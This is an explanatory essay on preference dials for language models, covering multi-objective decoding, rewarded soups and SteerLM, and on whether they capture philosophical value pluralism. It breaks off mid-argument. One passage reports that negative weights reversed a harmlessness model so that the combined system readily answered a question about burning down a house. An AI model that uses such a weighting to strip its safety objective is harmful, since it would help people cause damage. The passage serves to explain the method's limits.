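# Whether a few preference dials can capture value pluralism in language models

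## How preference dials work

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a simple rule picks one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then tune it so that its answers suit its users. The tuning usually produces a single model with the same fixed balance of qualities for every user.

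Since 2023, researchers have published methods that let users set part of the balance between qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness, verbosity and humor. These systems score each response on several qualities, each called an *axis*. The user chooses how much each axis counts, usually with a *weight vector*, a list of numbers that sum to 1, and the model's answers change without retraining. A *preference dial* is the control that sets one of these weights. Several of the methods act only while the model is generating text, which is called *decode-time steering*. The methods' developers say the dials serve people with different preferences, while critics reply that weights on a few axes turn disagreement about values into a choice of style.

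### One score for everybody

Ordinary tuning uses a *reward model*. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers use many thousands of these judgments to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The procedure also penalizes the language model for moving far from its original behavior, because tuning without this penalty tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

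Giving each response a single score averages over raters who disagree. Suppose six of ten raters prefer a brisk reply to a gentle one and the other four prefer the gentle one. The commonly used Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. For the ten raters pooled together, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favor of the brisk reply. The difference would be the same if all ten raters were undecided and each chose the brisk reply 60 percent of the time, so the scores don't show that the raters are split into two camps. Tuning on these scores moves the language model toward brisk replies for all ten people. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, describe this as aligning the model with a "consensus-based user", and they point out that engineers settle the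 trade-offs before training begins.

### Several scores and a weight vector

Dial methods keep the scores apart and combine them late. With $M$ axes there are $M$ reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_M$, and a user with weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$ values a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ at

$$r(x,y) = w_1 R_1(x,y) + \dots + w_M R_M(x,y), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad w_1 + \dots + w_M = 1.$$

Because the weights sum to 1, a user cannot ask for more of everything. Raising one dial lowers at least one other.

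In a made-up example, a blunt answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and a guarded answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.5 each, the weighted totals are 0.60 for the blunt answer and 0.65 for the guarded one, so the guarded answer ranks higher. With 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the totals are 0.72 and 0.59, and the blunt answer ranks higher. The ranking flips at a helpfulness weight of 5/9, or about 0.56.

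A real model shows the same kind of shift. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a model on weighted sums like this one and asked it which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed game from deer and ducks to moose and bear. With an even split, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and getting a license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused in one sentence.

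An axis can have more or less influence than its dial setting suggests. If one scorer's numbers vary widely across candidate responses and another's barely vary, the first will dominate the sum at equal weights. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) proves that an axis's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores. In its system, the harmlessness scores had about six times the spread of the honesty scores. A user who set helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to a third each would have given harmlessness about 52 percent of the influence, helpfulness 39 percent and honesty 9 percent. Developers can remove this distortion by rescaling every scorer's numbers to the same spread before adding them, but they have to remember to do it.

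The most direct way to use the weighted sum is to tune a separate model on it for each weight vector. Researchers do this to get a reference point, but it doesn't provide a dial, because every new setting requires another training run. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs and about 102 hours on a high-end graphics processor to cover eleven settings of just two axes.

### Multi-objective decoding

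Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, avoid the repeated training. Their method, multi-objective decoding, starts from one reference model and tunes one copy of it per axis, so that three axes take three tuning runs however many weight vectors people later choose. When a user asks a question, all the tuned models run side by side. Each assigns a probability $\pi_i(s)$ to every candidate next token $s$, given the prompt and the text so far, and the system picks the token with the largest value of

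$$\pi_1(s)^{w_1} \times \pi_2(s)^{w_2} \times \dots \times \pi_M(s)^{w_M}.$$

The chosen token joins the text, and the calculation starts again for the next one.

Suppose there are two tuned models and only two candidates for the first word of a reply. The helpfulness-tuned model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 and "Well" 0.4. The humor-tuned model gives "The" 0.2 and "Well" 0.8.

| Weights (helpfulness, humor) | "The" | "Well" | After normalizing | Choice |
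|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6^0.5 × 0.2^0.5 = 0.346 | 0.4^0.5 × 0.8^0.5 = 0.566 | 0.38 against 0.62 | "Well" |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6^0.8 × 0.2^0.2 = 0.482 | 0.4^0.8 × 0.8^0.2 = 0.459 | 0.51 against 0.49 | "The" |

Equal weights choose "Well" because the humor model gives it four times the probability of "The", while the helpfulness model gives "The" only one and a half times the probability of "Well". The choice switches to "The" once the helpfulness weight passes about 0.77, and other changes to the weight don't affect it. Over a whole reply the effect is smoother, because each of the hundreds of tokens has its own tipping point.

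Multiplying probabilities also behaves differently from averaging them. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.001. With equal weights of 0.5, the token's weighted product is 0.03, so it loses to a token that both models give 0.1. An ordinary average would favor the first token, 0.45 to 0.1. Under the product, any axis with a substantial weight can nearly rule out words to which its model gives very low probability.

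The reason for the product lies in the penalty for drift. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. When developers tune a model on the score $R_i$ with that penalty at strength $\beta$, the best possible result has a known form:

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \exp\!\big(R_i(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

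where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Now raise each tuned model to its weight and multiply. The exponents on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ sum to 1, so the reference model appears exactly once, and the scores add up inside the exponential:

$$\prod_{i} \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The right-hand side is the model that tuning on the weighted sum would ideally produce. No reward model runs during generation, because the tuned models' probabilities already reflect the scores.

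Shi and colleagues prove that the method is optimal in a particular sense. The response with the largest product is the one most probable under the reference model among all responses whose weighted score reaches a certain threshold. Several conditions have to hold for that:

- Each tuned model is the best possible one for its own score, and all of them started from the same reference model with the same penalty.
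- The penalty is smooth and strongly convex, and its slope has no finite value where a response's probability reaches zero. KL divergence qualifies. Total variation and chi-squared, two other measures of distance between distributions, do not.
- The search covers whole responses. The practical algorithm picks one token at a time, which is only an approximation to this.

A small example shows why the condition on the penalty matters. Suppose there are two axes and four possible responses. Each axis has its own top response, which scores 1 on that axis and −1 on the other. Of the two remaining responses, one scores 0.5 on both axes and the other scores 0 on both. With equal weights, the response that scores 0.5 on both is best. Without the penalty, however, each tuned model puts all its probability on its own axis's top response. The tuned models would be the same if the two remaining responses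 swapped scores, so no rule that uses only those models can reliably find the better compromise. A suitable penalty keeps some probability on every response, which preserves the information needed to find it.

In practice, tuned models are never optimal. For KL divergence, the authors bound the resulting loss by $2e^{C}\mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the largest gap in log-probability between a tuned model and its ideal version and $C$ limits how far the models have moved from the reference. They acknowledge that their analysis mostly ignores neural networks' function approximation errors. "Optimal" also refers throughout to the weighted sum of the scores, so if a scorer measures humor badly, even exact decoding will optimize for that flawed measure at the requested weight.

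The practical requirements are modest. The models can differ in size, but they must share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and all be held in memory at once. The weights can also be numbers such as 5 and −4, which still sum to 1. In a test with a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, those weights reversed the harmlessness model's effect, and the combined system enthusiastically answered a question about burning down a house. Systems that offer dials to users normally keep the weights between 0 and 1.

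### Other ways to build a dial

Rewarded soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, also tunes one model per axis. It then takes a weighted average of the models' parameters, the long lists of numbers that define them: $\theta = w_1\theta_1 + \dots + w_M\theta_M$. The result is one ordinary model, so generating text takes no more computation than usual. Averaging the parameters of two networks would normally produce nonsense. It works here because models tuned from the same starting point stay close together, and the points on the straight line between them turn out to perform well too. That regularity is empirical, and Shi and colleagues construct cases in which no average of the tuned models is the best model for the weighted sum of scores. If the regularity holds, and if a user's real preference is a weighted sum of the available scores, some average is optimal for that user.

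SteerLM instead puts the dials in the prompt, where a user writes the level wanted for each attribute. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the training procedure. Developers train a predictor on human ratings to score responses on a list of attributes, then use it to label large collections of conversations. They tune a language model on those conversations with the labels attached, so that it learns what a reply rated 4 for verbosity or 0 for humor looks like. Optionally, they generate new responses from the tuned model and train on those.

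Each attribute has its own scale from 0 to 4. Unlike weights that share a fixed total, the levels are set independently, so a user can ask for the maximum on all of them. Wang and colleagues' default set creativity, humor and toxicity to 0 and every other attribute to 4. The model's responses may not match the requested levels. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), original SteerLM training did not explicitly make them match, and SteerLM 2.0 adds a training stage to bring them closer.

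Directional preference alignment, from 2024, treats a weight vector as a direction in the space of scores and tunes one model to follow weights written into the prompt. Lee and colleagues' 2026 system also puts the weights in the prompt, which opens with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Earlier systems drew their training weights from a fixed distribution, while this one keeps shifting toward whichever weights the model currently performs worst on. The whole dial took about nine hours of processor time, compared with 102 for the eleven separate models.

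A model whose dial is in the prompt learns its axes in training, so a developer who wants a new axis will generally have to train it again. Multi-objective decoding mixes models at generation time, so the developer tunes one more model for the new axis and leaves the others unchanged.

### The axes on offer

An axis in these systems is defined by what its scorer measures, so its name can mislead. The humor axis, for example, uses a public classifier that sorts text into humorous and not humorous. Lee and colleagues observe that in practice it rewards short, casual replies over long explanatory ones. Their helpfulness axis favors thorough, fact-rich answers, so a user who moves the setting from helpfulness to humor also gets shorter replies.

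The table lists the axes that the systems of 2023 and 2024 offered and where each scorer came from. Anthropic published the dialogue data in the first row in 2022. People compared replies in about 160,000 conversations, judging helpfulness in some and harmlessness in others.

| System | Axes | Where the scorers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective decoding, on Anthropic's dialogue data | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humor | Two scorers built on GPT-2, a small older language model, and trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons; the public humor classifier |
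| Multi-objective decoding, on safety data | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Two public scorers from the PKU-Alignment group |
| Multi-objective decoding, on Reddit summaries | Quality, faithfulness | A GPT-2 scorer trained on human comparisons of summaries; a public detector of content that the source text does not support |
| Multi-objective decoding, on the HelpSteer data | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | One scorer released with directional preference alignment |
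| Rewarded soups, on summaries | Completeness, factuality | Public scorers from earlier summarization research |
| SteerLM, as Wang and colleagues trained it | Quality, humor, creativity, toxicity, plus the five HelpSteer attributes | One predictor trained on ratings by volunteers of the Open Assistant project and by paid HelpSteer annotators |

The HelpSteer attributes have the most explicit definitions. Correctness means that a response includes all the pertinent facts and no errors. Coherence is consistency and clarity of expression. Complexity is the depth of expertise needed to write the response, verbosity is the amount of detail, and helpfulness is an overall rating. About 200 annotators in the United States rated roughly 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on each attribute. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes the original SteerLM as also using human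 ratings. Its predictor learned from ratings of qualities such as humor and helpfulness, then labeled several existing datasets.

Preference dials with different names can control nearly the same thing. In the HelpSteer ratings, the correlation between correctness and overall helpfulness is 0.85, so a system would struggle to raise one without the other. Verbosity correlates with helpfulness at only 0.26, which leaves more room to adjust it independently. In an extreme case, Rewarded soups tested a conversational assistant by mixing four models tuned on four different scorers, all of which measured whether the answer was adequate. Other qualities conflict, which gives a dial between them a wide range. When Shi and colleagues tuned a model entirely for helpfulness, it averaged 1.91 on the helpfulness scorer and −1.15 on the harmlessness scorer. Tuned entirely for harmlessness, it averaged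 −0.83 and 1.62.

The systems in the table are outdated, but their axes are still in use. Since 2025, decode-time methods have changed how they combine scores much more than what they score. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) generates several continuations at a sentence or paragraph boundary and chooses among them using scorers for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain weighted sum with a game. Each axis is a player that offers the language model incentives for particular tokens, up to a limit set by the user's weight times the axis's own score, and the system computes the equilibrium at every step. The paper's experiments score helpfulness and harmlessness in one task, and add humor in the other, which uses Anthropic's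 dialogue data.

Karmakar and colleagues' system, from September 2026, scores helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A small model proposes seven candidate next steps, three add-on modules score them, and a tournament between the candidates decides which one to keep. In this system, changing the weights on the three axes made little measurable difference. The researchers tried seven weightings, from all the weight on one axis to an even split. Putting all the weight on honesty produced an honesty rating of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 that two mixed settings achieved. A composite rating of quality, safety and honesty varied by 0.028 across the seven settings, while the same rating for the unmodified base model, which ignores the weights, varied by 0.030. The researchers note that seven settings are too few to establish a trend. They did find that the axes matter, because the honesty rating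 fell sharply without the rescaling step.

Prompt-based dials also remain similar to the early versions. Lee and colleagues' October 2026 experiments use the same public scorers for helpfulness, harmlessness, humor, summary quality and faithfulness as multi-objective decoding did in 2024. *Steerable by Design* (November 2026) still includes a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels among its baselines. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) extends the weight vector from text to image generators, where the example axes are aesthetic quality and how well the picture matches its description.

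## What value pluralism claims

Value pluralism is the philosophical view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. Liberty, loyalty and knowledge are typical candidates. The view concerns the values themselves, so it could be true even in a society where everyone agreed. People who work on AI often use "pluralism" more loosely. Mushkani (2026) observes in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* that they tend to treat it as representing diverse values, preferences, users or outputs. A humor dial might represent one of these well and another badly.

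### One value or several

Monists hold that there is only one ultimate value. A hedonist, for example, thinks friendship and knowledge matter only so far as they add to pleasure. Monists can still recognize many different goods in everyday choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives the example of choosing between painting a picture, which produces beauty, and reading a book, which produces knowledge. A monist thinks both are good because of how much they yield of some further value. Full pluralists deny that any such further value exists. Listing several qualities therefore doesn't make a system pluralist, since a monist could accept five axes and regard each as a rough measure of the user's well-being.

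The best-known defender of pluralism is Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas. In a 1988 address printed in The New York Review of Books, Berlin gave examples of real goods that conflict. Total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs, rigorous justice leaves no room for mercy, and an artist may produce a masterpiece by neglecting a family that ends up in misery. People pursue each of these goods for its own sake, and Berlin thought the idea of a world containing all of them in full was both unattainable and incoherent. Bernard Williams, a moral philosopher influenced by Berlin, concluded in *Conflicts of values* (1981) that nobody can conceive of a situation in which all conflict between values has gone and nothing of value has been lost.

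Conflict between values doesn't by itself refute monism, because a monist can hold that one correct formula settles every case, as the political theorist George Crowder notes. Berlin denied that there is such a formula. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he complained that grading all values on one scale turns moral decision into something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

One argument for pluralism is that someone who makes the right choice can still reasonably regret what she gave up. Williams and Michael Stocker thought this would be odd if the options differed only in how much they contained of a single value, since she would have more of the same thing. Thomas Hurka defended monism with a counterexample. Suppose you can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. A hedonist gives the ten, but it seems reasonable to regret that the first person gets nothing. One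 answer, given in the encyclopedia, is that this isn't *moral* regret, because a hedonist counts pleasure and doesn't care whose it is.

Monists also appeal to simplicity, since a bare list of values leaves unexplained why those values are on it. Patricia Marino responds that a shorter explanation is no better if there really are several values. Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that most philosophers find monism implausible, and adds that the debate depends on how to tell one value from two, a matter on which philosophers have made little progress. Anyone who draws up a list of preference axes faces the same difficulty.

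### Why pluralism is not relativism

Value pluralism differs from relativism in limiting what can count as a value. Berlin illustrated relativism with the remark that you prefer coffee, I prefer champagne, and there is no more to be said. On his account of pluralism, people can pursue many different ends and still be fully rational, and they can understand, admire or condemn ends they don't share. But another human being must be able to see the point of those ends. Berlin's example of people who fail this test is a group who worship trees only because they are made of wood, and who have no further answer when somebody asks why. *Moral pluralism* (Weinstock, 1998) likewise distinguishes pluralism from relativism by the rational constraints pluralism places on what can count as a moral value.

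Berlin also refused any compromise over slavery or torture for pleasure. So a pluralist has no reason to want a language model that will argue for whatever position a user selects. Berlin believed that values are objective, but pluralism doesn't require this. The encyclopedia treats pluralism as independent of any particular theory of what makes moral claims true.

### A parent, two citizens and two diners

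Three situations tend to get mixed up in talk about serving people with different values.

A woman's teenage son has dented a neighbor's car and begged her to keep quiet. When the neighbor asks the mother whether she saw anything, she cares about both loyalty to her son and honesty toward her neighbor, but she can't act on both. The conflict is between two values held by one person, not between people who disagree, and it doesn't imply that either value is false.

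Berlin and Williams (1994), in *Pluralism and Liberalism*, discuss a similar pair, justice and loyalty. Crowder had argued that pluralists must accept that reason does not determine such choices. Berlin and Williams reply that no general rule puts one value first in every conflict, but there can still be a reasonable answer in each particular case, because the importance of a value varies with the circumstances. If the neighbor is about to blame another boy, the mother has more reason to be honest. If the dent is tiny and her son is already saving to pay for it, she may reasonably put loyalty first.

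The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson would advise the mother not to weigh the two values at all. Anderson's own example is a person who can save a dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She holds that in ordinary moral thinking, people consider what they owe to a mother and what they owe to a friend, without working out which of them is worth more. Chang objects that people sometimes do have to compare such goods, and that they can do so without finding a property the goods share.

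Suppose one citizen thinks that a dying adult of sound mind may ask a doctor for help to die and that the law should permit it, while another thinks doctors must never intentionally end a life. They could disagree for several reasons. They may both value self-determination and the protection of life but rank them differently. They may both appeal to dignity, which one understands as control over one's own death and the other as a worth that no illness can reduce. Or they may disagree about a fact, such as whether legal safeguards would stop relatives from applying pressure. Moral disagreement doesn't prove pluralism, because it can come from a factual dispute like this one, and even two utilitarians who agree that only happiness matters could vote differently. Pluralism offers an explanation for disagreements that remain once people agree on the facts, and John Kekes argues that it helps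 people see such disagreements without blaming them on the other side's wickedness.

The case of the two diners is easier. One orders the fish and the other orders the curry. Neither thinks the other is mistaken, and neither needs a reason beyond liking the dish, so they have nothing to argue about once both are served.

The subject matter doesn't determine which of these situations applies. Suppose the second diner ordered the curry because she thinks it is wrong to kill fish for food. The waiter writes down the same order, but she now holds a *value position*, a view about what is good, right or permissible, and she believes the man across the table is doing something wrong.

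### Incommensurable values

Many pluralists add that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no common measure for ranking them or trading them off. The idea comes from Greek mathematics, where the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the diagonal of a square to its side. Aristotle later suggested that some goods may be too different to measure in a single unit such as money.

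Chang counts six ideas that philosophers have called "incommensurability" and recommends keeping the word for the lack of a common unit. Pleasure and fairness are incommensurable in this sense if nobody can truthfully say that fairness is 20 units more valuable, or three times as valuable. A person may still be able to rank them. For example, someone can be sure that telling a patient about a serious illness matters more than avoiding an awkward conversation, and have no idea what it would mean to say how much more. Chang calls two things *incomparable* if nobody could rank them in any way, even as equals. Berlin and Williams use "incommensurable" more broadly, for values that also lack any general procedure for resolving conflicts between them, such as a fixed order of priority.

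Some people hold fixed priorities among values. One value *trumps* another if any amount of the first outranks any amount of the second. Strict versions of duty-based ethics have this structure, since they hold that no benefit could justify a lie. In moderate versions, the duty prevails until the stakes become enormous, and Chang's example is the prevention of a nuclear holocaust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* treats trumping as separate from incommensurability, because trumping is compatible with exact measurement. Trumping still matters for preference dials, because a person with a firm priority has no exchange rate between the two values.

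Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, described a case in which even ranking seems out of place. Somebody offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, and you are indignant. Raz thought that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He didn't think the indignation arises because companionship is worth more, since then everyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. The objection limits Raz's claim, but for someone who has joined those conventions, asking how much companionship counts against income would still misdescribe what they care about.

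Value pluralism allows compromise. Berlin expected people to balance values such as liberty and equality in concrete situations, and to set priorities that are never final. He objected to a formula fixed in advance for all cases. James Griffin went further and argued that a single scale doesn't require a single value behind it. He thought people rank quite different goods by their worth to a life, and that this ranking is the scale. If Griffin was right, adding several scores into one total doesn't by itself commit anyone to monism. The usual doubt is whether "worth to a life" is just the monist's one value under another name.

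### Two careers and a small raise

The small-improvements argument is the most widely discussed argument that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other. In Raz's version, the options are two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a small raise is better than the same career without it.
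3. The legal career with the raise is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were exactly equal, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical one.

If the two careers were equal, the second and fourth steps would imply that the raise makes law the better career. By the third step, it does not, so the careers are not equal. By the first step, neither is better.

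If both careers are worth 70 and the raise is worth 1, law is now worth 71 and wins. It would still win if the raise were worth only 0.01. Any method that gives each option one number will let the tiniest improvement break a tie. But a tiny raise doesn't seem to settle real choices between careers.

Critics mostly attack the third step. The raise may make law the better choice even if the person doesn't see that it does. Perhaps one career was better all along and she can't tell which, for instance because she doesn't know how she would feel after twenty years in an orchestra. Someone who is very unsure would react to a small raise exactly as the argument describes.

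Others, including John Broome, think the trouble is vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases, and counting hairs doesn't resolve them. "Better than" may have them too, in which case it is neither true nor false that law is the better career. This explanation has the advantage of relying only on vagueness, which everyone already accepts. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, but his argument relies on a principle about comparisons to which several philosophers have produced counterexamples.

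Chang accepts the argument's conclusion but denies that it makes the careers incomparable, because two things can also be related in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which Chang calls being *on a par*. Chang's example compares Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. The example then adds a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before, until the last is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference of a single kind can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. The weak point is this claim about small differences, which looks like the reasoning that losing one hair never makes a man bald.

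On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. Two people could then choose opposite careers without either being in error. This is about as much support as the philosophy gives for individual settings.

Letting people choose freely in such cases carries a risk. Suppose a musician switches to a legal career slightly worse than the one she originally turned down, which is permissible because neither it nor her musical career is better. She then switches to a musical career slightly worse than her first. Each switch is permissible, but together they leave her worse off than when she started. This can't happen to someone who always chooses the option with the highest numerical total. Defenders of hard choices reply that a career rewards commitment, and Chang suggests that by committing to one of two options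 on a par, a person creates a reason to stay with it.

These accounts differ over why a small raise fails to settle the matter, but not over whether people often face choices where it seems to fail. A system that claims to serve people's values has to respond to those choices somehow.

### Why a preference is not yet a value

In economics and in AI training, a preference is a ranking of one option above another. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that rankings represent values poorly. Behavior reflects impulse, addiction, fashion and social pressure as well as considered judgment, and a ranking doesn't distinguish among them. Someone who puts career before relationships produces the same data whether the cause is ambition or other people's expectations. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) adds that a rater may misunderstand the options or try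 to influence the system's future behavior.

Rankings also leave out people's reasons for their values, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a community split over harmful speech. One group argues that free speech helps people find the truth and govern themselves, and the other argues that dignity and safety come first. Each group could respond to the other's argument and perhaps change its mind. A system that stores only preferences records two opposite rankings, which makes a serious disagreement look like a difference in taste.

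Reasons matter most when a new case comes up. If the diner who ordered curry merely dislikes fish, a better recipe might win her over. If she objects to killing fish, no recipe will, though she may eat a soy imitation. The kitchen can't predict either response from her order. Similarly, the comparisons behind many helpfulness and harmlessness scorers record only which reply a rater picked under each heading, so two raters who picked the same reply for different reasons leave identical records.

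Defenders of preferences have answers to this objection. Economists exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, and philosophers have proposed correcting preferences for bias or counting people's preferences about their own preferences. Edelman and colleagues respond that each fix depends on a judgment from outside the theory, for example about what counts as full information.

A bolder defense holds that value is the satisfaction of preferences. This handles complicated choices rather well. If someone can't decide between a hot bath and a doughnut, that is a fact about her desires, and the theory doesn't need baths and doughnuts to have an ingredient in common. But people want things that are bad for them. Griffin therefore counted only informed desires. Yet something other than desire then seems to decide which desires count, and Griffin recognized the danger that such theories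 become plausible "only by, in effect, ceasing to be desire accounts".

The practical defense of preference rankings is stronger. A ranking can reflect any concern a person has, including a moral one, and it lets an institution act on what people want without judging their reasons. Kidney exchanges and school-choice systems already work this way. A developer who is uneasy about deciding whose reasons are good enough has grounds to prefer this approach. Edelman and colleagues also concede that their alternative, models that represent values together with their structure and justification, is still mostly theoretical. So rankings will often be the best method available, particularly when there are few options and people agree on what the ranking is for. They work less well when someone has to justify a decision to a person who disagrees with it, or extend it to a case that nobody ranked.

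### Four tests for a system that claims to serve pluralism

1. *Can the system express different verdicts?* The two citizens should be able to get answers that reach different conclusions about assisted dying and give the reasons for them. If moving a dial changes only the warmth or length of the answer, the user has chosen a *style setting*, which affects the manner of a response and leaves its verdict or advice alone. Given Berlin's limits, a refusal to defend slavery wouldn't count as a failure.

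2. *Can it express different meanings of the same value?* Both citizens could turn harmlessness up to the maximum. One would count prolonged suffering as the harm to avoid, and the other would count the killing. Mushkani describes a project on images of public spaces in which participants proposed 634 concepts and workshops reduced them to six criteria, including safety and inclusivity. Majority votes then turned people's judgments into training data. Raters favored the resulting model over the original more often than not, but many comparisons came out neutral, and a neutral answer may have hidden disagreement about what a criterion meant.

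3. *Can it respect firm priorities and hard choices?* Someone who would never lie for any benefit needs a limit that no amount of helpfulness can buy off. Someone choosing between the law and the clarinet needs a system that can leave the question open after a small raise. Spizzirri charges that weighted sums merely suppress such conflicts by arbitrary choice of weights.

4. *Can those affected contest its terms?* Mushkani distinguishes people who supply data to a system from people with *procedural standing*, who can influence, challenge, revise or appeal decisions about it, including decisions about its categories. Every system has to simplify. Mushkani accepts this when the system has a limited scope, its developers document their reasons and keep a record of dissent, and the people it affects can seek revision. Access to a dial is not enough to pass. A user who sets harmlessness to 0.3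 has decided how much the harmlessness score counts, and has had no say in what the scorer treats as harm.

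## The argument that user-set weights serve pluralism

A model tuned to one average set of preferences will serve some of its users badly. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that averaging, though often called democratic, smooths over legitimate differences between individuals and between groups. Supporters of preference dials share this concern and propose letting each user set the balance between preferences. Whether that serves pluralism depends partly on what a pluralistic model is supposed to do.

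### Three kinds of pluralistic model

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three ways in which a language model can be pluralistic. Most later research uses their definitions. One example is *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works available by mid-October 2026, which illustrates the differences with the question of whether the city should expand its car-free streets.

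- *Overton pluralism* means presenting the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political scientists' term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Here the model would describe three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, and keep current access.
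- *Steerable pluralism* means faithfully adopting a perspective that someone supplies, such as a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a culture. If a user tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it explains that priority and follows it through to a recommendation.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving answers in the same proportions as a stated population. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent over the three positions, a model that answers the question many times should split the same way.

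These aims can conflict, and each suits different work. A researcher who wants to simulate survey respondents needs opinions in the right proportions, but a customer-service department doesn't want its assistant's opinions to vary at random. Matching proportions also means repeating a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Overton pluralism gives fringe views false balance when its window is badly drawn.

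Ordinary tuning seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with survey answers from several countries, before and after tuning, using a distance that is 0 when the proportions of answers are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and it rose in nearly every other comparison. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, reports that tuning models to follow instructions also makes them worse at adopting different people's subjective judgments. So there is a loss to repair, but a dial steers the model toward a perspective supplied as a list of weights, which doesn't restore the proportions.

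### Scoring a model on its trade-offs

Sorensen and colleagues also propose a type of benchmark that comes close to a formal definition of a working dial. A *trade-off steerable* benchmark has several objectives $o_1, \dots, o_n$, each of which gives the model a score. A *commensurating function* $f$ combines the scores into one number, for example by a weighted sum, and the benchmark uses a whole family $\mathcal{F}$ of these functions, one for each balance that a user might want. Let $\mathcal{M}_f$ be the model when it is set to balance $f$. The model is steerable if, for every $f$ and $f'$ in the family,

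$$f(\mathcal{M}_f) \ge f(\mathcal{M}_{f'}).$$

The model, then, has to do at least as well by a user's own balance when set to that user's weights as when set to anyone else's. One possible overall score is the sum of $f(\mathcal{M}_f)$ over the family, which rewards a model both for being good and for following the setting.

Suppose two users weight helpfulness and harmlessness 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.8. The table compares a model whose responses depend on the weights to one whose responses do not.

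| Model and setting | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Total for the 0.8/0.2 user | Total for the 0.2/0.8 user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive model, set to 0.8/0.2 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Responsive model, set to 0.2/0.8 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Unresponsive model, any setting | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The responsive model passes because each user does best at their own setting, and its overall score is 0.78 + 0.74 = 1.52. The unresponsive model also passes, since a tie satisfies the inequality, and it scores higher overall, at 1.60. In one way that is the right result, because both users are better off with it. But it also means that a good benchmark score doesn't show that the dial does anything. Karmakar and colleagues' system, whose ratings barely changed across seven weightings, shows that an unresponsive dial is plausible.

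According to the roadmap, language models had no standard benchmark of this type in 2024. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) made one by adapting two existing datasets in which people had annotated several responses to each question. One, the Moral Integrity Corpus, labels chatbot replies by the moral convictions they reflect, so the trade-offs can involve moral values as well as the style of an answer.

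### The case for dials

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People weigh the same goals differently. One person accepts some risk in return for a fuller answer, while another would rather the model held back.
2. A weight vector records how a particular person weighs them.
3. Mixing models according to that vector produces the response that suits it best.
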